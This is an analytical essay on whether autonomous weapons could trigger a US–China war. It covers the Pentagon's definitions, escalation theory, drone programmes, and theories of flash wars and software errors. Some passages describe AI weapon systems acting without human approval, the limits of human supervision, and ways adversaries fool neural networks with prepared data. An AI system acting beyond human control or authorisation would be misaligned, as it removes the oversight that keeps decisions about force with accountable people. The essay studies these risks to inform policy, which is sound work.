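# Could autonomous weapons trigger a war between the United States and China?

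## The question and the terms it needs

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once a person has switched them on, can find and attack targets without further human approval. US and Chinese warships and aircraft regularly meet in the western Pacific, and more and more of the craft on both sides are uncrewed. Officials and analysts have therefore asked whether a clash or a malfunction involving one of these machines could start a war between two nuclear powers. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "autonomous", "escalation" and "trigger" to mean different things, and some of the alarming claims are true under one meaning but doubtful under another.

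Suppose a US Navy patrol boat with no crew is sailing near a shoal that China and the Philippines both claim, and a Chinese destroyer approaches it. The destroyer might open fire and sink the boat, or the boat might launch a missile at the destroyer and kill thirty sailors.

After the sinking, the United States has lost a machine. The president can protest, ask for compensation, send another boat or order a strike, without the pressure that American deaths would create. After the missile, China has thirty dead sailors and a public that will probably want to know how the government will respond. The stakes of an incident tend to be lower when only a machine is lost, but not when people are killed, whether a person or a machine fired the weapon.

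Autonomy also matters more if the boat kills the sailors than if the destroyer sinks the boat. In a sinking, it hardly matters whether software or a remote operator in San Diego was steering, because the incident stays small as long as nobody is aboard. If sailors die, much depends on whether any American chose to fire and, if none did, whether Washington can show that and Beijing would believe it. The roles can also be reversed, with a Chinese drone shot down or an automatic gun on a Chinese ship killing an American aircrew.

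### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which also sets out who must approve such a weapon. It defines the system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. Older quotations have "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed. The definition may change soon, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), though no new text appears to be public yet.

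The directive does not apply to mines or to unarmed craft, even if they steer themselves. So if the patrol boat near the shoal carries only cameras and radar, it is not an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, though the destroyer could still sink it. The wider term is "uncrewed craft", which means any ship, submarine or aircraft with nobody aboard.

Most military drones have been remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flies the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, for example, and decides when to release each weapon. Such a drone has a human "in the loop", meaning a person must approve each attack.

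The Close-In Weapon System, a gun that the US Navy put on its ships in the 1980s, detects incoming threats and can fire on them faster than any person could. Sailors supervise it and can switch it off, an arrangement usually called having a human "on the loop". Directive 3000.09 still counts a weapon as autonomous if operators only supervise it, so by the Pentagon's definition the Navy has had autonomous weapons on its ships for about forty years.

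The crew of Israel's Harpy makes even fewer decisions. They launch it toward an area, where it searches for radar signals and dives on the source without anyone choosing the particular radar. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) uses the Harpy as an example of a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets. Tan adds that autonomy is partly a choice, since somebody has to decide to let the system act.

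The Pentagon uses the term semi-autonomous for a large category of weapons between the Reaper and the Harpy. These weapons may track, identify and home in on targets by themselves, but an operator must have selected either the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as such a group, but a class of ship does not. This rule is harder to apply when the targets move. Tan imagines a swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of tanks that aerial scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack. Ships scatter too, and a flotilla near a shoal may have fishing boats and coastguard cutters among it.

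Governments have not settled on a common definition either. After about a decade of work, negotiators in Geneva agreed in September 2026 to characterise lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the operator, but they have not yet agreed that this is a definition. France has reserved the term for weapons that could change their own rules of operation, which would exclude both the Navy's gun and the Harpy. Usage varies even within the US government. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described Directive 3000.09 as maintaining that a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) had already objected to similar statements on the same grounds.

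Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon official for emerging military capabilities, returned to the subject in October 2026 with Lauren Kahn, a former adviser in the same field. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, so asking whether a weapon is autonomous is the wrong question. A weapon is more autonomous the more discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, and that discretion depends on both the technology and how people decide to use it. People currently use the same label for everything from a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS to an imagined machine that decides for itself whom to kill.

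This seems right for the risk of war, as the shoal shows. A gun that can fire only at something rushing toward its own ship can make fairly few kinds of mistakes. A boat ordered to search a hundred square miles of busy water for a week, and to attack any warship of a certain type, can make many more, including when no American is watching. Both are autonomous weapons under the directive. How dangerous such a weapon is near a Chinese destroyer depends on what it may attack, over what area and for how long, and on whether a person can call it off.

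Horowitz and Kahn also separate the weapon from the software that helps staff officers find and recommend targets. They don't count this software as a weapon system, because people decide what to do with its output and then pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, instead argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The dispute affects how incidents are counted. If a targeting program mistook a Chinese destroyer for something else and a human crew sank it, killing sailors on board, the incident would not involve an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though a machine's error had led to it.

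### Escalation by accident, by misjudgement and by choice

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A US commander may regard a boat's warning burst as routine, while the captain of the Chinese destroyer regards it as the first American gunfire ever aimed at a Chinese warship in those waters. Under this definition, the captain's view is enough to make it escalation.

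RAND then sorts escalation by how it comes about. Escalation is accidental when it follows from an act that nobody with authority intended. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The British raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. A patrol boat whose software mistakes a destroyer for a target could also cause accidental escalation. So could a captain who misunderstands or ignores orders, since RAND counts front-line forces acting against their leaders' wishes as a form of accident. An enemy can contribute to an accident too, and the Pentagon's list of reasons a weapon might fail includes jamming, decoys and cyberattack. If Chinese jamming made the American boat misfire, each government could blame the other with some justification.

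Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other. It is harder to spot because the act itself is intended. In late 1950, US-led forces drove deep into North Korea. American leaders had considered the possibility that China would enter the war and dismissed it. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and the advancing forces crossed its threshold without knowing where it was. China then sent in its army. For some forty years, historians thought the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, which the forces had crossed well before they neared the Yalu.

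In an uncrewed version, the US Navy sends out boats to follow Chinese submarines and sees this as surveillance that puts no lives at risk. Beijing concludes that the boats are there to help destroy its submarine-based nuclear missiles in a first strike, and the crisis gets worse even though every boat works perfectly.

Deliberate escalation is escalation that someone chooses for its expected effect. The aim may be a direct advantage, and a standard case is Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which was meant to strangle the British economy. Deliberate escalation can also be a message about what will come next, and a government might sink an empty boat to send one.

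These categories overlap. A misfire can provoke a deliberate reply, and a deliberate reply to a false report of an attack is partly accidental. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Threats can deter a government from choosing to escalate but can't deter a malfunction, and Morgan and colleagues warn that measures to deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely. For example, keeping forces at high readiness to shoot back is a deterrent, but it also means that more weapons are closer to firing.

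Escalation between the two countries can stop short of war. A direct exchange means US and Chinese forces firing on each other, as they did in Korea from 1950. This excludes a single unanswered shot, a collision, and a fight between Chinese and Philippine vessels in which American forces take no part. If the destroyer sinks the boat and the United States responds with sanctions, the dispute has escalated without a direct exchange.

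### Three readings of "primary trigger"

A trigger is the event that starts the fighting, not the dispute that made fighting possible. The phrase "primary trigger" could mean any of three things.

"Primary trigger" could mean the first event in the sequence. An autonomous weapon would then be the primary trigger of a war if it fired or was sunk before anything else happened, and a historian would need to know only the order of events to decide.

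It could mean an event without which there would have been no war. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires judging whether the two countries would have gone on living with their dispute if the boat had stayed in port that week. If they would soon have fought over something else, the boat determined when the war began and perhaps little more.

Or it could mean the most likely of all the possible triggers, as judged before the event. An incident with an autonomous weapon would then have to be more likely to start a US–China war than a collision between crewed ships, an ordered attack on Taiwan, a fight that begins with an ally, or any other trigger. Even the most likely trigger may be improbable. If a dozen different events could each start a war, the most likely one might account for only a fifth of the total danger.

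The American Revolutionary War shows how much these readings can differ. On April 19, 1775, British troops and colonial militia faced each other on the village green at Lexington, Massachusetts, and somebody fired. Neither commander had ordered the shot, and nobody has established who fired it. A general exchange of fire followed, then more than six years of war. RAND treats the shot as accidental escalation that began the war but did not cause it. The shot was a trigger in the sense of being the first event, but almost certainly not in the sense of being necessary for the war. The colonies were arming, the British were marching out to seize their weapons, and the two sides would very probably have fought soon anyway. The shot is also a poor candidate for the likeliest trigger, because in March 1775 an ordered fight over the militia's gunpowder and cannon would have seemed more likely to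 start a war than a stray shot.

An autonomous weapon could easily play the same role as that musket. If a Chinese invasion fleet were already on its way to Taiwan and US forces were moving to meet it, a machine might well fire the first shot, simply because machines would be out in front. It would be misleading to say that the weapon had brought about the war just because it fired first. In ordinary speech, "primary" means more than "first", so the claim needs support on one of the more demanding readings.

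### From an encounter to a war

However one reads the phrase, four links lead from an encounter at the shoal to a war. The first is contact, meaning that the boat and the destroyer come close enough for something to go wrong. The second is an incident, such as a collision, a seizure or a shot. The third is an armed reply by one government, which could have protested or waited instead. The fourth is a failure to contain what follows, so that each reply leads to another and neither government stops it. A war requires all four, so it is less likely than any one of them.

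Autonomy affects some links more than others. Cheap uncrewed craft can make contact more frequent, and faulty software can turn contact into an incident without anyone deciding to. People ordinarily decide whether to make an armed reply, though an automatic defence on the other ship could fire within seconds. Containment depends mostly on political leaders, who have longer to respond and strong reasons to use that time. There is some reason to think they usually do. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation.

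## What the two militaries have fielded and who may order fire

How often autonomous weapons could play a part in encounters or incidents between the two militaries depends on how many each country has deployed and who may order them to fire. Most of the autonomous weapons in the news are prototypes, have been shown only in parades, or are still being planned. When an American and a Chinese destroyer meet, the autonomous weapons most likely to be present are older designs: the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System and China's similar automatic guns, the Type 730 and Type 1130.

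### American drones, delivered and planned

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told *The Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would harass the invasion fleet for about a month, giving the rest of the American force time to arrive. Drones used this way would not trigger the war, because China would already have started it. But to be useful they would have to be close to Taiwan before the fleet sailed, and in those weeks they could encounter Chinese ships while war was still avoidable.

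The Pentagon does not seem to have nearly enough drones for this. When the Biden administration launched the Pentagon's Replicator programme in 2023, it promised several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The programme had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025, according to Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Most of them were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

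A Switchblade circles an area, then dives on a target, but an operator watching its video normally picks that target. Most of what Replicator delivered therefore probably did not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The model Replicator bought flies only about 40 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so operators would have to launch it from Taiwan or from a ship already in the strait.

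Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of officers chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead. Limited early testing had left the weapon unready for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, and units received their new drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

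Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, including technology, culture, industry and oversight. The technical ones bear most directly on incidents at sea. Image-recognition software small enough to run on a drone performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory version. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that such ships still can't detect whales or pods of dolphins as well as people can, because there is too little data to train them on. Gray also raised the problem of a seagull flying into an engine intake. A crew would clear the intake and make repairs, but the boat near the shoal might drift, perhaps toward the destroyer.

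Some programmes have moved much faster. LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that a small American company copied from Iran's Shahed, was flying in combat less than a year after the company won its contract in summer 2025. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that the defence company Anduril started making self-flying combat aircraft in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. These aircraft are large enough to carry sensors and computers that small drones can't.

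Steckler therefore thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones. That mix would offer little reassurance about the shoal, because only the large craft have the range to reach disputed waters by themselves. Even a force with few autonomous weapons could send most of them to the places where US and Chinese forces meet.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo dated November 30. The planners are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump a candidate for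 commander by January 7. They want the command to begin work by October 1, 2027.

Congress must pass a law to authorise a new command of this kind, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that it may not do so in this year's defence bill. If it doesn't, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate whatever powers the department already has.

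The command's main job would be to get drones built and supplied. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that its planners want regional commanders to choose their own mix of drones, since operations in the Pacific differ from those in Europe. If the command succeeds, more uncrewed craft will operate near China, and they will come into contact with Chinese forces more often. The published plans do not change who may order the craft to fire.

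The slow deliveries offer only limited reassurance. Steckler expects that a major war with China would remove most of the eight obstacles, though not the dependence on Chinese parts or the shortage of factories. Officials might start bypassing normal procedures during the crisis before such a war. In May 2025, in peacetime, the Pentagon had already ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget.

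### Chinese drones, on parade and in service

China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, including models that could fly into battle beside crewed fighters. Three US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that Pentagon officials had concluded the American programme was behind. The parade showed that China has built the airframes, but it is weak evidence of how many it has, how well the software flies them or whether they can choose a target. The same reporters found it unclear which country is ahead, because many programmes are still in development and the budgets are secret.

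The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone shaped like a flying wing, is probably the furthest along of the advanced types. The Chinese air force has released footage of it flying in formation with a crewed J-20 fighter. The Jiu Tian is a newer jet drone with a 25-metre wingspan, and its promoters say it can release a swarm of smaller drones in flight. It appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 and first flew in December 2025. That first flight does not establish that it can release a swarm, let alone that the swarm can find its own targets.

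The Chinese drones that Japan and Taiwan most often track near their airspace, such as the missile-capable TB-001, are remotely piloted, like the American Reaper.

Less is known about China's uncrewed vessels. The 2025 parade included two types of very large uncrewed submarine, and Chinese shipbuilders have exhibited armed uncrewed boats, one of them displacing about 500 tonnes. Beijing has not published how many are in service or what they may do without human permission. That permission is hardest to give to a submerged submarine, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. If the submarine carries torpedoes, its commanders must either authorise attacks before it leaves port or accept that it won't make any.

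China has worked on drone swarms for years. In 2020 a state electronics company released film of a truck launching small attack drones from a rack of 48 tubes. The film is better evidence that the launcher worked than that the drones could make their own decisions. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China was developing systems in which dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input, and that it was experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions. These claims come from officials of a rival government and concern work still in progress.

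Ukraine provides a rough check on how far drone swarming has advanced. It makes millions of drones a year and has strong reason to automate them, yet Steckler found that its swarms still operated under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy called the state of swarming "overstated". China could be well ahead of Ukraine in swarming, but nobody has shown this publicly.

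China's army is also reportedly training soldiers to fight other countries' machines by corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This is sensible defence from the Chinese side, but the destroyer's crew might deliberately confuse the software of the armed boat near the shoal without knowing what the boat will do as a result.

### What American rules allow

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler describes as deliberately loose. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgement hours before a shot, by deciding where an autonomous boat may search, for how long and for which targets. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when the current version came out in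 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive does require that weapons pass realistic tests and that people be able to step in if one begins to behave in ways nobody intended. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The US Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would amend the US Code to make the Pentagon give notice of such waivers.

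Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. These include automatic guns that protect a crewed ship from sudden attack, if an operator supervises them, and, since 2023, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed craft, if they aim at objects rather than people. The boat near the shoal could therefore carry an anti-drone gun that no senior official had reviewed. If the Chinese destroyer sent up a small drone for a closer look, the gun might destroy the drone before the American supervisor identified it. An American weapon would then have fired first, although nobody would have died.

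The rules may soon loosen. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered a new version of the directive, which had not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of *Washington Post* reporting. The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force.

The memorandum gives some idea of what is coming by directing agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requiring military AI to be "controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that standard as easily as one in the loop. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so even a published directive may not contain the whole policy.

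Some senators want firmer limits. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a rushed revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force.

The Pentagon, however, anticipates a larger role for AI in targeting. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the manual for deciding what US forces shoot at. It did not publish the manual, but Bloomberg obtained it and NDTV carried the story. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress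 in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

This passage is in a chapter about the future and does not authorise anyone to use such systems now. The manual also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for what they attack. It says AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Still, officers prepare according to doctrine, and they now have an official reason to prepare for weapons that act first while people monitor them.

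Asked about the manual, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This may well be accurate for AI-assisted targeting in 2026. In the war with Iran, software helped staff process up to 5,000 possible targets a day, by one official's count, and people were responsible for the strikes. But the Close-In Weapon System can select and strike incoming missiles by itself, so the official's statement is true only if "AI" excludes older automation or if shooting down a missile does not count as a critical decision. Either reading is defensible, but under both, an automatic gun could still mistake a Chinese helicopter for a missile.

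The Pentagon has also resisted limits that others tried to set. Early in 2026 it took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred its models from use in fully autonomous weapons.

Internal safeguards also look weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The sample was small, and some projects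 were at an early stage. But human monitoring has to be planned, and the office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

### China's narrow ban and its belief in "war control"

China has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The closest thing is its diplomats' statements to the United Nations. Since 2018, China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which at first sight is a stricter position than the American one.

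China defines the weapons it wants to ban so narrowly that the ban would cover few of them. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks listed five features such a weapon must have: it must be lethal, operate with no human intervention during the entire process, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China called weapons of this sort "unacceptable" and contrasted them with "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that hunts ships on its own but obeys a recall order would fall outside the ban, and so would the Harpy and every automatic naval gun.

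On a cynical reading, China wants credit for supporting a ban that would not require it to give up anything. Chinese officials may also sincerely see loss of control as the danger and care less about who picks each target. Either way, the definition is almost no guide to what a Chinese captain may allow a machine to do.

American diplomats have also been reluctant to accept limits. At the Geneva session in September 2026, the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify targets chosen by AI, and of language about systems operating "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

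Chinese military writing covers escalation more fully. Textbooks from the army's academies use the term "war control" for leaders' deliberate efforts to control whether a war breaks out, how large and intense it becomes, and how it ends. Leaders are supposed to do this through good intelligence, careful planning, tight central command and close control of targets and timing. The same writings strongly emphasize seizing the initiative early. They treat escalation as something competent leaders can manage.

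Critics think this confidence is itself dangerous. A strike that Chinese planners regard as limited and carefully timed might look to Washington like the start of something much larger, and that misreading can lead to inadvertent escalation. Seizing the initiative early also leaves the other side less time to work out what is happening. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel drew on Chinese texts and interviews with Chinese strategists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, but considerable confidence that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. Leaders who expect a conventional war to stay conventional may take bigger risks in fighting one.

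Autonomous weapons make the objection stronger, because war control depends on forces at the front doing what leaders ordered, and a malfunctioning weapon may not. Leaders who are confident that they control their own forces may also assume that Washington controls its forces equally well, and so treat an American misfire as deliberate.

China may be slower than the United States to let machines decide when to fire, whatever its engineers can build, because a leadership so attached to control has strong reasons to keep that decision for itself. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and political officers serve alongside commanders throughout the force. A drone that could fire on an American ship without human approval would take one of the most consequential decisions in Chinese foreign policy away from the Party.

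This argument seems persuasive for an encounter at the shoal, where radio links work and Beijing has good reason to keep a person in charge. It is weaker for a war over Taiwan. If American jamming cut the links to Chinese drones, commanders would have to either let the drones attack without human approval or give up using them to attack. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer software they can program in advance, and could see it as a way to increase central control.

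### Written rules and conduct in a crisis

Even a complete set of rules for both countries would leave much about their forces' behaviour uncertain, because the same rules can produce very different behaviour. American pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to attack, while in Afghanistan in the late 2010s the wait could be an hour. The law of armed conflict had changed little between the two periods, but local rules of engagement and commanders' willingness to take risks had changed.

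Steckler notes that the United States has no rules of engagement written for autonomous weapons, and that nobody has settled whether such a system can ever act in "self-defense". American captains have a standing right and duty to defend their ships and crews without waiting for permission. It is unclear how much of that duty applies to a boat with no crew to protect. If it applies in full, the empty boat near the shoal could fire on a destroyer about to ram it. Its operators might prefer to lose the boat, but they would have to decide that before it sailed or keep a working link to it.

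Outsiders can't check how the Pentagon has handled such choices. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not comment on whether any particular weapon had gone through the directive's review. Chinese captains' orders are at least as secret.

Commanders may also be more cautious than official policy. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis off Yemen in 2024, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Another captain, short of sleep and expecting a missile, might have installed it immediately.

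## Theories of how an autonomous weapon could start a war

No autonomous weapon has started a war, so the case that one could is theoretical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) found too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, and thought people could argue logically either way. Each theory therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about the weapons and the governments that deploy them.

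### Two machines reacting to each other

The best-known theory comes from an analogy with the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that a trading program had started the fall by completing in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. Other firms' high-speed programs then reacted and drove prices down further. Later research pointed to several causes, and prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but automated trading at least made the "flash crash" worse.

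In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate a fight before people can intervene. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He compares a flash war to a stock market "flash crash". Rival militaries, like rival traders, keep their programs secret, so neither side can test beforehand how their programs will interact.

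An exchange of fire might start near a shoal where an American boat and a Chinese boat, both armed and uncrewed, have standing permission to shoot in self-defence. The Chinese boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. The American boat's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and fires a missile. The Chinese boat detects the launch and fires back, as do other craft on the same network, before any officer on either side has looked at a screen.

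*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) described the same danger for swarms that face each other at close range in a severe crisis. A sensor that mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame could be enough to trigger fighting, because each side's software has a split second to evade or shoot, and waiting might mean losing the whole swarm. Interactions between programs have already escalated in commerce. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

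Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" to suspend trading when a price moves too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on a single day in August 2015. No equivalent body can halt a clash at sea. Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that war has no good way to call a timeout.

A navy could build automatic safeguards, or "circuit breakers", into its own weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a proposal for safeguards that narrow what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set intensity. But the side whose weapons pause first may lose them. Losing a few uncrewed boats would be a small loss compared with a war, but an admiral whose drones were protecting a crewed aircraft carrier might not be willing to accept the risk.

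A flash war requires both governments to have authorised software to fire on the other's craft, and to have placed their craft within range of each other. The automatic guns now on US and Chinese ships could not sustain a flash war on their own. They shoot at objects rushing toward the ship, so guns on two opposing ships would have no targets. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

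Distance also slows the fighting. An anti-ship missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and faster software can't shorten the flight. Boats also run out of missiles, and then somebody has to decide whether to send more. A flash war is more plausible as a few minutes of fighting among machines already close together than as an entire war that ends before any leader hears of it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that warfare at machine speed along a whole front might be several decades away.

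Horowitz's main reply is that militaries want weapons that work, and one that might start an unwanted battle does not meet that standard. He adds that leaders want to control how far a crisis goes, so they dislike limiting their own choices. Armed forces do put up with computer networks that they know hackers can enter, but Horowitz answers that these networks at least work well until somebody attacks them, while an algorithm with poor training data may fail by itself.

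Competition, however, pushes militaries to give machines more authority. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events outpace human reactions. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to respond. Horowitz's argument seems stronger for peacetime patrols, since neither navy gains much by letting a boat fire without human approval, but Work's concern carries more weight in a war over Taiwan.

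Keeping people in charge may not be enough to prevent a war. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange during a flash war that nobody can afterwards explain. Neither side in the story had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story illustrates how people can also be rushed, though as fiction it is not evidence that this would happen.

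### Errors that software repeats

A single autonomous weapon can cause an incident even if its opponent is not automated. Image-recognition software learns from examples and can fail on scenes that differ from them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons. The water near the shoal is one such environment, with fishing boats that work for a militia, white coastguard cutters, and weather that no training set fully covers.

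The errors can look absurd to a person. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* describes a demonstration by Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which a program labelled a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush as a baby with a baseball bat. An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that specially prepared false data can make a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, give a wrong answer with high confidence.

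Scharre worries more that many weapons could make the same mistake because they run the same software. A hundred boats with the same program and the same view of a blurred shape will all classify it the same way, whereas a hundred tired sailors would probably make different guesses. If the boats are wrong, they may all attack until somebody stops them or they run out of ammunition.

A human on the loop is a safeguard only if they can understand what is going wrong in time to stop it. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents become "normal" in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly causes the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the main failures all occurred within 13 seconds. The operators faced about 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open. A sailor in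 San Diego supervising a dozen boats might have less than a minute to work out why one of them has begun tracking a destroyer.

These theories assume that someone has deployed a weapon with permission to attack crewed ships without human approval. Neither the United States nor China has publicly given any craft that permission in peacetime. Horowitz adds that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military, and that tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes. Software may already make fewer mistakes than people on some tasks.

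Horowitz also suggests that an autonomous weapon is most dangerous soon after it enters service, when its users expect too much of it and have not yet seen it fail. In this account, people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little even after it has improved, and only later about as much as they should. Thorough testing could shorten the period of excessive trust, which makes the Pentagon's deep cuts to its testing office harder to defend.

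### Warnings a machine may miss or fail to send

Naval officers usually warn before they shoot, by calling on the radio, changing course, switching on a targeting radar or firing across the other ship's bow. Johnson argues that a system built to pursue tactical advantage might ignore an attempt to calm things down, or mistake it for preparation for an attack. If the Chinese destroyer fired a warning shot past the American boat, a human captain would probably understand the shot as an alternative to sinking the boat, but software that had learned to treat any gunfire as hostile might shoot back.

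A related problem is that some orders people can follow would be hard to program as a set of rules. Scharre points out that a commander can tell a sailor, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." The sailor may not know exactly what that means, but will understand what the commander fears and act accordingly.

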